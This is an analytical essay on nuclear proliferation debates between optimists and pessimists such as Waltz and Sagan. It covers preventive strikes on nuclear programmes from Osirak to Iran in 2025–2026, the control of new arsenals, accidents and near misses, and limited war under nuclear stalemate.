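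*H* is the harm a state expects to suffer if its rival gets nuclear weapons. It includes both the small chance of a nuclear attack and the concessions that the rival could extract without one. Suppose *H* is 100, and a strike would do the state 30 units of harm and have a 60 per cent chance of ending the rival's programme. On average, the strike would prevent 60 units of harm and cause 30, so it is worth making.

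Now suppose that even a successful strike would only delay the rival's bomb by five years. If the harm from the bomb is spread evenly over thirty years, the delay prevents about 17 units of it. With a 60 per cent chance of success, the strike prevents 10 units on average but still causes 30. Repeating it every five years does not help, because each strike causes three times as much harm as it prevents.

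Waltz argued that a country that survives a limited attack can restart its nuclear program, so the attacker must be ready either to attack again or to occupy the country. He thought both "forbiddingly difficult" and concluded that such attacks were unlikely.

A strike is worse for the attacker if it makes the rival more likely to build a bomb. Say the rival has not decided whether to build one, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it will. The expected harm is 40. A strike delays any bomb by five years but also convinces the rival's leaders that they need one, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. The expected harm rises to about 67, and the attacker also loses 30 by carrying out the strike.

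A delay can still be worthwhile if the situation might change in the meantime. If there is an even chance that the rival's government will fall within the five years and its successor will drop the programme, the original strike saves about 35 and is just worth carrying out. People who defend preventive strikes usually hope for something like this, and the hope is not foolish.

A strike is also less worthwhile if the rival might already have a weapon. If a city is valued at 5,000, a 1 per cent chance of losing one adds 50 to the expected loss from the strike, raising it from 30 to 80. Even a strike with a 60 per cent chance of ending the programme is then no longer worthwhile.

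All the numbers are invented, and a frightened government could easily put *H* at 1,000. Waltz's reply therefore shows that a limited strike is often a bad idea, but not that governments will recognize this.

### Officers and preventive war

Sagan thinks that armed forces are especially likely to miss it. Waltz had argued that soldiers are no keener than civilians to use force in a crisis. Sagan allows that this may be true of military interventions in general, but gives five reasons why officers should look more kindly on preventive war:

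1. People who join the armed forces, and then spend a career in them, are more inclined to think that war is coming anyway, so "better now than later" sounds right to them.
2. Their training defines victory as defeating the enemy, which leaves out most of the diplomatic and moral costs.
3. They prefer offensive plans, because an attacker can choose the moment and follow a prepared script.
4. They plan one step at a time, and so concentrate on the war and neglect its aftermath.
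5. They see running the postwar world as the politicians' job.

Much of his evidence comes from Washington in the years after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. NSC-68, an April 1950 policy paper for President Truman, rejected preventive war. It argued that an atomic attack would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop it from overrunning most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans and allies would find the attack repugnant. That September, Truman dismissed the head of the Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, for recommending preventive war to the press.

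Senior American officers continued to recommend preventive war against the Soviet Union in private. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining of the air force warned that the survival of the United States would soon depend on "a small group of proven barbarians". In mid-1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, briefed President Eisenhower. According to a memorandum from the time, the group's report pointed unmistakably towards starting a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States. That November the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Arthur Radford, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee a successful outcome only if war came before the Soviet Union had plentiful atomic weapons.

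According to Sagan, Eisenhower, himself a former general, had no moral objection to preventive war against the Soviet Union but was put off by the likely aftermath. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Waltz makes the same point about occupation.

By 1954 the Soviet Union had possessed the bomb for five years. Waltz's theory says that a small arsenal should have deterred these officers from recommending war, but it did not. Two presidents turned them down. Some civilians shared the bias, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, who both favoured preventive war for a time. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, however, Truman's military and civilian advisers agreed that he should not use the atomic bomb in Korea.

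The United States next considered attacking China's nuclear sites, in the early 1960s. The Joint Chiefs wanted to explore the option, possibly using nuclear weapons, while senior State Department officials expected a nuclear China to remain weak and cautious. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations sounded out the Soviet Union about joining an attack or at least standing aside. The Soviets refused, and fear of their retaliation helped dissuade the United States from attacking. China tested its first weapon in 1964.

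Five years later the roles were reversed, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China. Their troops had clashed on the border, and the Soviet armed forces practised bombing runs against mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. The Politburo did not approve the attack. Sagan attributes this at least partly to the United States putting its nuclear forces on alert. An optimist would instead credit the few nuclear weapons China had by then. Both may have mattered, and it is unclear from this case how much each did. The case does show that a government may seriously consider attacking a state that already has the bomb, which Waltz found hard to imagine.

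Studies of whether soldiers are more willing than civilians to go to war have had mixed results. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), found that American officers had been no more eager for war than civilian officials, which is the strongest evidence for Waltz's side. Todd Sechser compared many countries in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (2004) and found that states with strong civilian control were on average less likely to start military action, which supports Sagan. Neither looked specifically at attacks on nuclear programmes.

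Sagan's best example of officers getting their way is the non-nuclear preventive war that Pakistan's military-led government started in 1965, when it attacked India to seize Kashmir before India had finished building up its army. But elected civilians ordered Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025, so civilian control does not always prevent such attacks. Sagan never claimed that it did, but his theory explains the attacks that governments rejected better than the ones they carried out.

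### The record from 1941 to 2000

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programs. It covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. A state counted as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet minister authorised one that did not happen, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private.

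They then tested what made attacks and near-attacks more likely. Earlier violent conflict between the two states had a strong effect (estimated coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006) that is unlikely to be due to chance. A team that reran the original data and code in 2020 got the same figures. Attacks were also more likely when the state with the programme was highly autocratic or the two governments had very different foreign policies.

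Most of the attacks took place during wars already under way. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway from 1942. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states have targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of countries without nuclear weapons.

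Several governments have planned or considered attacks on a rival's nuclear programme that they never carried out. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help to attack a South African plant. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. The United States came close to attacking North Korea in 1994, when William Perry, the defence secretary, was prepared to risk a war.

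In the working-paper version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. That looks too strong given Fuhrmann's own cases. Indian officials held back from attacking Kahuta partly because they expected the world to condemn them, and the United States decided against attacking North Korea partly because of the likely military losses. Such fears sometimes matter, but the statistical result probably means that they do not stop governments that feel threatened enough.

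An optimist can fairly say that these attacks did little damage up to 2000. The raid on Iraq in 1981 killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and did not start a war. Many of the wartime attacks would have happened even if the target had been a power station. But if India had raided Kahuta, the attack might well have led to war with Pakistan, and the study counts raids but not the wider conflicts around them. Sobek, Foster and Robison find that states on the path to nuclear weapons get into more armed conflicts of all kinds.

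### Osirak and al-Kibar

Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. The attack took less than two minutes, and Israel lost nobody. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have made three, four or five bombs. Israel had already tried sabotage in 1979, when it set off explosions at a French plant that damaged the reactor cores before delivery. Some strategists now expect states to use sabotage against rivals' AI projects.

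Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* argues that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor achieved very little, although many American officials later credited it with preventing Iraq from having nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium. Iraqi scientists expected the reactor to make about 2 kilograms a year, and the CIA estimated closer to 1, though Israel estimated 8. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move heavy, radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times in front of French technicians, and France would then have cut off the fuel.

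After the raid, Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a secret programme. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while it worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. In 1990, Jafar estimated that Iraq would have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

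The best argument for the raid on Osirak is that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved extremely hard. In *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses newer Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer accepts this but finds that the attack also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter disagrees that the programme was new, because he says Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. They agree that the attack increased Iraq's determination, and Braut-Hegghammer concludes that a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

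By the earlier calculation, the attack on Osirak did very little harm and brought little benefit, and it may have raised the chance that Iraq would build a bomb. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds as a military operation but leaves the attacker less secure. The attack gave Israel a delay, and Israel was lucky that a later war stopped Iraq. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* points out that the coalition that attacked Iraq in 1991 did this, and that Saddam had provoked the coalition himself by invading Kuwait.

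Syria is a better case for the optimists about air strikes. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. President George W. Bush had declined to order an American strike because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country, but Israel's attack caused little. Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the site and never produced a bomb. Few governments complained, though many had condemned the raid on Osirak.

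Syria had only one important facility and depended on foreigners to build it, so bombing that one building could do what years of bombing might not do to a larger programme. The Belfer Center makes a similar distinction between attacking a suspicious research reactor and attacking a state that is mastering every step of making nuclear fuel.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran was much closer to the second kind. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) gave reasons to doubt that bombing would work there. Iran had spread out its facilities, it might have secret ones that an attacker would not know to target, and its own scientists could rebuild what was destroyed. They also thought an attack less likely than newspapers suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two most recent heads of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service,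 had suggested that even a nuclear-armed Iran would not threaten Israel's existence, while Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke of annihilation.

Israel and Iran fired on each other directly in April and October 2024, so the condition that had been missing was in place by 2025. On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, beginning the Twelve-Day War, and the United States later bombed Iran's underground sites. On 17 June the leaders of the G7 countries declared that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. They did not quite endorse the attack, but their response was far from the condemnation Israel received in 1981 for bombing Iraq's reactor. Such attacks seem to have become less politically damaging to the attacker.

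Another war began around the end of February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and again gave its nuclear programme as a main reason. Waltz was right that an attacker would have to repeat a partial strike, but wrong to expect that this would discourage governments from attacking.

By August 2026 Iran was not known to have a nuclear weapon, according to a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva (2026), which described the war as ongoing. Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told CNBC that Iran had not decided to build a bomb before the attacks, and that nobody knew whether the attacks had since led it to do so. If she is right that Iran was undecided, it resembles the rival in the example above, which had a 40 per cent chance of building a bomb until it was attacked. Within days of the first strikes, Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's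 preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, predicted that they could have this effect, but nothing made public by August 2026 confirmed that they had.

Some people conclude from the attacks on Iran that pursuing a bomb provokes an attack, since Iran's enrichment gave its enemies a motive to strike and a deadline for doing so. Others conclude that Iran should have finished building a bomb, as North Korea did, since nobody has bombed North Korea since its first test in 2006.

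North Korea is a less encouraging example than it looks, because it survived the period before its nuclear weapons were ready largely by being able to devastate South Korea with conventional weapons. The American general Gary Luck warned that if the United States tried another Osirak there, the North Koreans "will be coming south". Iran could also make threats, above all to close the Strait of Hormuz and to use the Lebanese militia Hezbollah against Israel, but these were not enough to protect it. A government that cannot protect itself while it builds the bomb does not really have the choice recommended in the second lesson.

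Both lessons are partly right, because a state is vulnerable between starting a weapons programme and having a weapon. Iran spent years close enough to a weapon to frighten its rivals but without one to deter them, which is probably the most dangerous place to stop. Governments that draw the second lesson will want to build weapons faster and more secretly. If Debs and Monteiro are right, this will make their rivals more willing to attack on suspicion, even of programmes that do not exist.

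## Protecting and controlling a new nuclear arsenal

A state with nuclear weapons has to prevent enemies from destroying them and its own people from firing one without an order or setting one off by mistake. Waltz expected new nuclear states to manage both. Sagan doubts they will, because they must rely on thousands of officers, engineers and guards who have their own routines and interests.

### Why armed forces leave weapons exposed

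Sagan took his theory from the study of firms and bureaucracies. Two founders of that field, James March and Herbert Simon, argued that people in large organisations try to act rationally but can attend to only a small part of what matters. Officers therefore tend to accept the first plan that looks good enough. They look for danger where they have met it before, and they judge their work by things they can count, such as the number of bombers ready to fly, which may be a poor guide to how many would survive an attack. They also learn mostly from failure, so they are unlikely to discover that a force is badly protected until someone attacks it.

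Thousands of people can act together only by following routines, which an enemy can learn. In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser said that Israel's fear of Egyptian bombers deterred war. Egyptian fighters patrolled every dawn, when their commanders thought an attack most likely, and landed at 7.30 so that the pilots could have breakfast. Israel attacked at 7.45 and destroyed most of the air force on the ground, where many of the planes stood wing tip to wing tip. An enemy that learned the routines of a small nuclear force might be able to destroy it in the same way.

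The parts of an armed force also compete with one another. Commanders would rather spend money on more missiles than on concrete shelters or missile-carrying trains, and new ways of hiding weapons often need new units, which the old units resent. Sagan thinks officers favour preventive war, and those who expect to strike first see little point in paying for weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike. The same rivalries make accidents more likely. A commander can avoid blame for an accident by blaming the operator, and sacking one person is easier than changing a procedure. Operators keep quiet about their mistakes because they know this.

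Civilian leaders can overrule all of this if they are strong enough. But in many of the states that have sought nuclear weapons, soldiers have run the government, or civilians have feared a coup so much that they promoted officers for loyalty instead of competence. Sagan expects such states to take longest to protect their weapons. He starts with the United States, which should be a hard case for his theory, because if a professional military under firm civilian control had these problems, others should have them worse.

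### Bombers, submarines and caves

In the mid-1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, planned to move them in a crisis to overseas bases around the Soviet Union. This practice dated from the Second World War, when enemy air strikes did not threaten its long-range bomber bases. Now a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed the bombers there, and they were more vulnerable because air force rules kept each base compact to save money on pipes and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, warned of the danger. The command resisted, partly because it feared embarrassment in Congress, and changed its plans only after the analysts appealed directly to the leaders of the air force.

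The American navy did not want missile submarines, although they later became the hardest part of the arsenal to destroy. Its leaders feared that the missiles would take money from other programmes, and its submariners thought their job was to sink ships with torpedoes. Supporters needed the backing of the Killian Committee, a panel of civilian outsiders. The air force was just as slow to adopt long-range missiles. In 1956 General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command, ranked them sixth among the weapons the air force needed, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile.

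The Soviet Union's trouble keeping secrets came mostly from its routines. In 1962 its crews in Cuba laid out air defence sites in the same star pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts find missiles the Kremlin badly wanted to hide. In the early 1970s an American submarine, the *Halibut*, found a secret naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk because the Soviets had put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. Many of the messages on it were not in code. The United States could then follow Soviet missile submarines on their Pacific patrols, and the Soviet General Staff suspected nothing until a spy told Moscow.

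Newer nuclear states have made similar mistakes. Pakistan built roads with unusually wide curves outside the garages where it kept its M-11 missiles at Sargodha, and Sagan notes that the same kind of road had revealed Soviet missile silos. North Korea tried to hide nuclear waste at Yongbyon, but American analysts recognised the storage sites because they closely copied a Soviet design.

China is Sagan's main example of delay. It tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure second-strike force until the early 1980s, despite Soviet nuclear threats in 1969. The officers in charge of its missiles kept asking for more of them but did little to protect the ones they had. They began hiding missiles in caves only after Mao Zedong approved a weapons institute's proposal in 1975. He accepts that technical problems and the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution also slowed China down, and it is hard to say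 how much of the delay was the military's fault.

Waltz can fairly reply that nobody attacked. He argued that nuclear weapons are small, light and easy to move, and that very few have to survive. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 but had no missile submarines on patrol until 1968. Pakistan had no mobile missile that could reliably reach Delhi until about 2003. Both spent years with forces that an enemy might have destroyed, and no enemy tried, presumably because none could be sure of finding every weapon. Sagan answers that if "fuzzy thinking" led the superpowers to build far more weapons than they needed, as Waltz says, it could lead others to build forces that are too weak. That is logical, but Waltz has the stronger argument on this point so far. Satellites and AI may weaken it by making weapons harder to hide.

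Governments whose nuclear weapons are vulnerable to attack scatter them, put them on alert and authorize more people to fire them, rather than simply trust their enemies to be cautious.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the resulting problem in the early 1990s. Nuclear weapons must always work when the leader orders their use and must never go off otherwise, but most measures that help with one make the other harder. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, distinguishes negative from positive controls. Negative controls stop people from using a weapon, for example through rules that two people must act together or electronic locks that will not arm a warhead without a code. Positive controls make sure that an order gets through and that the crew can carry it out. If a state relies on negative control, its weapons may never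 be fired if its capital is destroyed, but relying on positive control risks someone firing them without an order.

Suppose a state has 20 warheads. In peacetime it keeps the nuclear cores in two vaults, the rest of each warhead somewhere else and the missiles at a third place. Nobody can fire a weapon unless three separate groups cooperate. In a crisis the government fears an attack on the vaults, so it assembles the warheads and sends them out on ten mobile launchers, with two warheads on each. It also gives the crews authority to fire if they lose contact with the capital, a practice called pre-delegation. The example below uses invented numbers, with each attack and each crew independent of the others.

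| | In store, disassembled | Dispersed, ready to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Targets an enemy must destroy | 2 | 10 |
| Enemy's chance of destroying each | 90% | 70% |
| Chance that some warheads survive | 19% | 97% |
| Crews able to fire by themselves | 0 | 10 |
| Chance that each fires without a valid order | – | 0.1% |
| Chance of any such launch in the crisis | close to 0 | 1% |

Dispersing the weapons makes it almost certain that some would survive an attack, but it also creates a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear launch that nobody ordered. High alert adds to the danger by leaving less time to check whether a warning is real. The enemy may also see the launchers leave and think an attack is coming.

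On Waltz's view, the state should have left its warheads in the vaults. In the earlier example, a 0.1 per cent chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attacker, and keeping the warheads in the vaults gave a 19 per cent chance. Even if the enemy had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each vault, there would still be a 2 per cent chance that at least one survived. So if Waltz is right that a few surviving warheads are enough, a government can have both deterrence and tight control, as long as it believes him and wants its weapons only to threaten retaliation for attacks on its homeland.

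Pakistan also relies on nuclear weapons to stop the larger Indian army, which it could not do if the warheads stayed in storage. Narang thinks that Pakistan controls its weapons tightly in peacetime and keeps their parts separate, but that early in a war it would probably send short-range Nasr missiles towards the front with few physical locks on them. If the crews lost contact with their leaders, he writes, each brigadier with a Nasr battery would have to decide whether the country was about to fall, so Pakistan might have ten red lines for nuclear use instead of one. Narang infers this from Pakistan's strategy because its procedures are secret. He expects North Korea to delegate control early too, because it could not count on its communications surviving an American attack.

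Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses a red line. Pakistan faces this danger, but it also helps deter India, which has to consider how those commanders might act as well as how the government might.

China long did the opposite. It stored its warheads apart from its missiles, practised putting them together after a simulated nuclear attack, and seems to have planned to give crews the ability to fire only when it sent the order. That requires a communications system that still works after a nuclear attack, which a new nuclear state may not be able to afford. China itself has begun to move away from this approach by keeping some warheads with its operational forces.

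A frightened dictator will delegate this kind of authority, though optimists used to argue that none would, for fear of coups. In the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave commanders in his Special Security Organisation, some of his most trusted men, control of 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 with chemical ones. They were to fire at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had come under nuclear attack, and they were to treat a loss of contact with the capital as one sign of this. On 28 January, American bombs set off an ammunition store near Basra, and the explosion was so large that both the Soviet Union and Israel asked Washington what had happened. Sagan argues that Iraqi officers could have mistaken it for a nuclear attack, though they did not.

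Democracies have also delegated control over nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower approved their use in advance for some emergencies. A chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes such advance approval as something governments would much rather avoid, because they have to approve an attack without knowing when or how it will happen. British missile submarines still carry everything their crews need to launch. Narang thinks that such states can delegate in peacetime because they trust their crews and procedures, although small risks add up over the decades.

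### Accidents that nobody planned for

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these technologies interact in ways that no designer foresaw, and one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Sagan applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found several examples in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

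At the start of the crisis the air force had ten test missiles at Vandenberg base in California. It put nuclear warheads on nine of them. On 26 October it fired the tenth over the Pacific, because the test was scheduled. Nobody seems to have considered that the Soviet Union might know about the nine warheads and then see a missile rise from the same base.

Two days later, operators of a new radar system reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The air defence command learned the report was false only when nothing exploded. Someone had put a training tape of a simulated attack into the live system.

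At Malmstrom base in Montana, officers broke the safety rules by rigging their missiles so that they could launch them without anyone else's help. When investigators looked into this after the crisis, someone altered the evidence so that senior commanders would not find out. The commands did not change their procedures after any of these incidents, and Sagan says they repeated many of the same dangerous operations in the October 1973 alert.

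Extra safety devices can cause accidents. The United States had a radar station at Thule in Greenland to warn of a Soviet missile attack, with alarms to detect a nuclear explosion there in case the radar went silent. In case the alarms failed too, a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs circled overhead to see whether the base was still standing. If the bomber had crashed and caused a nuclear explosion, the radar would have gone dead and the alarms would have reported a nuclear attack. A B-52 did crash near Thule in January 1968. The conventional explosives in its bombs blew up and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

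Sagan expects new nuclear states to do worse, for several reasons:

- Their first designs may be crude. United Nations inspectors thought that a rifle bullet might have set off the bomb Iraq was designing before 1991.
- Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking safety, and a state that cannot test its weapons finds it harder to make them safe. South African engineers judged that their own first device did not meet the safety standards they were drawing up.
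- Many of them border their rivals, so they have only minutes to judge a warning. In the early Cold War, when bombers were the threat, Washington and Moscow had hours.
- Political upheaval leads people to take risks. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across its own territory, partly because the head of the weapons programme wanted a success to protect it from radicals.

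When Sagan wrote in 2001, India and Pakistan also lacked formal programmes for screening the people who handle their nuclear weapons. The American programme removed 2.5 to 5 per cent of its certified staff each year as unsuitable.

### Are small arsenals easier to control?

Much of this evidence comes from a superpower that kept bombers in the air and missiles ready to launch within minutes. Jordan Seng argued in *Less Is More* (1997) that a minor nuclear state needs neither. It has few weapons, so a few trusted people can guard them. It can protect the weapons by hiding them, so its leader does not have to launch quickly and has less need to delegate the authority to launch.

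Karl (2001), in *Lessons for Proliferation Scholarship in South Asia*, makes a similar case for India and Pakistan. He argues that simple forces have fewer ways to fail badly, and that a country without an advanced warning system cannot launch in response to a false alarm from one. Pessimists had expected both countries to deploy assembled weapons, but three years after their 1998 tests neither had done so.

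Sagan and Karl agree that small arsenals kept in separate pieces are safer, and Sagan would like Russia and the United States to do the same. They disagree about whether new nuclear states will keep their weapons that way. Twenty-five years later, Karl was largely right about Pakistan in peacetime, since SIPRI lists none of its warheads as deployed. India, however, now deploys a few warheads and has some of its forces at sea, and neither country's arsenal is as small or simple as it was when Karl wrote.

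False alarms can also come from intelligence reports. Just before Pakistan's tests in May 1998, intelligence officers told Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to bomb the test site. They may have misidentified a fighter, or an Israeli cargo plane carrying Benjamin Netanyahu's armoured cars. Or they may have made up the threat to push Sharif into ordering the tests. The optimists' argument about simple technology does not address threats that officials invent.

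An accident in 2022 is a better test of both sides. On 9 March an Indian cruise missile took off from near Sirsa, in northern India, turned towards Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the border. Pakistan's military said it was unarmed and had spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace. Nobody died. India said nothing in public for two days and then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August its air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures.

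The launch illustrates Sagan's argument well. India has firm civilian control and a professional air force, yet its crews launched a missile at a nuclear-armed neighbour by mistake. Indian officials first blamed the equipment and later blamed three officers. A similar accident happened in January 2001, when a manager at an Indian missile factory touched the start button while showing a live Milan missile to the country's defence secretary. The missile struck and killed the programme's quality control officer.

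But the missile of 2022 belonged to a conventional unit, which keeps missiles ready to fire, and not to the nuclear forces that Seng and Karl were writing about. If India stores most of its nuclear warheads separately, as it appears to, the same mistake by a nuclear crew would usually have launched a missile without a warhead. Simple storage would then have worked as the optimists say, although it would not protect the warheads that India now deploys.

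Pakistan's response fits Waltz's argument. One missile could not have destroyed Pakistan's arsenal, so its leaders could wait to find out what had happened without risking the arsenal. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. A government that had to launch its weapons on warning or lose them could not have waited safely.

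The accident also happened when tensions were low. If the missile had strayed in the first days of May 2025, when Pakistan was expecting an Indian attack, its officers would have had good reason to think the attack had begun, and they might already have had launchers in the field. The optimists' safeguards are strongest in peacetime, and the 2022 accident did not test them in a crisis.

### What near misses can prove

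People cite near misses as evidence that nuclear weapons are dangerous and also that the safeguards work. Every near miss is some evidence for both, because something failed and something else prevented a disaster. In 1962, a training tape in the radar system caused a false warning of an attack on Tampa, but nobody fired before checking whether the city had been hit.

A near miss proves that a particular failure can happen. In 2022 an Indian crew accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, so nobody can now say that such an accident is impossible. Near misses are much less useful for estimating how likely a disaster is. Suppose that there have been 30 serious false alarms and none has led to a launch. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all 30 ended safely would still be 74 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it would be about 4 per cent. So 30 safe endings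 make a very high risk unlikely, but we cannot use them to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million.

The risk of accidental war also depends on how likely each remaining safeguard is to fail, and a crisis can make all of them less reliable at once. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times will all fail together once in a million. If the stress of a crisis makes each fail once in ten times, all three will fail together once in a thousand. Sanaei (2021), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, describes the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, when reports came in of 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British jet shot down there and unidentified jets over Turkey. Together they looked like the start of a Soviet attack. The fighters were a small escort for the Syrian president, the British plane had broken down, and the jets over Turkey were a flock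 of geese. Officers thought the reports were connected because they were already on alert.

Known near misses are also a poor basis for comparing countries. The United States has opened many of its records, while Pakistan and North Korea have not, so a short list may only reflect secrecy. On balance, the near misses support Sagan's claim that organisations keep making dangerous mistakes and are slow to learn from them. They do not show that an accidental nuclear explosion is bound to happen soon, and the fact that there has never been one is some evidence against this.

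### Does loose control deter?

Loose control of its nuclear weapons might help a country deter its enemies. If the weapons could go off without an order, enemies have a reason to leave the country alone, even in a dispute too small for any leader to choose nuclear war. Sanaei uses a simple model to show that the same danger should also frighten the country that owns them.

In the model, a state without nuclear weapons decides whether to threaten a nuclear-armed one. The nuclear state can give in or respond. If it responds and the challenger does not back down, they fight, and there is a chance *ρ* that the war becomes nuclear although neither leader wants it to. The nuclear state knows *ρ*, but the challenger can only guess. Let *v* be what the nuclear state loses by giving in, *w* the value to it of a conventional war and *C* the cost to it of a nuclear war. If it expects the challenger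 to stand firm, it should respond only when

*ρ* < (*w* + *v*) / (*w* + *C*)

If a government's payoff is −1 for giving in, −0.5 for a conventional war (the value of *w*) and −1,000 for a nuclear war, it should respond only if *ρ* is below about 0.05 per cent. A government with tight control can therefore do better by fighting over the issue, while one with loose control should give way. A government does best when its control is tight but everyone else thinks it is loose.

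To test this, Sanaei gave each nuclear state a score from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five problems: a history of trouble between soldiers and civilians, no regular change of government, poor warning systems, no backup communications, and threats that leave little time to react. For 2000, Pakistan scored 5, India 2, the United States, Russia, China and Israel 1 each, and Britain and France 0. Sanaei then compared these scores with military disputes since 1945, including threats and displays of force as well as fighting. States with higher scores were targeted less often and, when targeted, were less likely to respond with force. Both results were statistically significant in all four versions of the test.

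Few states have nuclear weapons, though, and only Pakistan had the top score in 2000, so the results may depend heavily on a handful of countries. Coups and poor radar could also affect how a state behaves in a dispute for reasons unrelated to nuclear accidents. Sanaei calls the index somewhat arbitrary and tries another method, which estimates each state's risk from its record of disputes. This second method gives similar results, but it has to assume that one of the two predictions is true to test the other.

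Even if Sanaei is right, loose control can raise the danger of nuclear war while making disputes rarer. If it halved the number of disputes that turn into fighting but raised the chance that each one goes nuclear from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the overall danger would be five times as high.

Caution also requires leaders to know how loose their control over the weapons is, and Sagan's evidence suggests that they often do not. The commanders above Malmstrom never learned what their officers had done to the missiles. In October 1998 Abdul Qadeer Khan, Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist, called the country's nuclear control system flawless. A leader who believed that would see little risk in starting a small war, and within months Pakistan sent troops into Kargil.

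## Limited wars between nuclear-armed states

Pakistani troops moved onto the heights above Kargil less than a year after their country's first nuclear tests. The timing made many scholars suspect that nuclear weapons encourage small wars even if they prevent large ones.

### Snyder's paradox and Jervis's doubt

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the best-known version of this idea in *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965). If two rivals can both retaliate after a nuclear attack, and both know it, neither has much reason to start a nuclear war. Each can then fight a conventional war with less fear that it will become nuclear. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox, because stability between the nuclear arsenals makes smaller wars more likely. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, recall that during the Cold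 War this paradox made American strategists worry about a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Many of them wanted to increase the risk that any war there would become nuclear. They called this "coupling" and avoided describing it as destabilising.

Snyder's argument works only if leaders are confident that a limited war will stay limited. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Robert Jervis doubted that they could be. Fighting makes accidents and false alarms more likely, and a government that is losing may panic, so even an army that can win a conventional war cannot guarantee that it will stay conventional. If even a border war might turn nuclear, the fear of nuclear war should discourage border wars too.

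The disagreement is over how small the chance is that a limited war turns nuclear. In the earlier example, an attacker stood to gain 1 from the war and to lose 1,000 if it turned nuclear. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, the expected nuclear loss is 0.1, and the war may still look worthwhile. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is 10, which is ten times the gain, and fighting would make no sense. Nobody knows the true chance, and two governments in the same crisis may guess differently.

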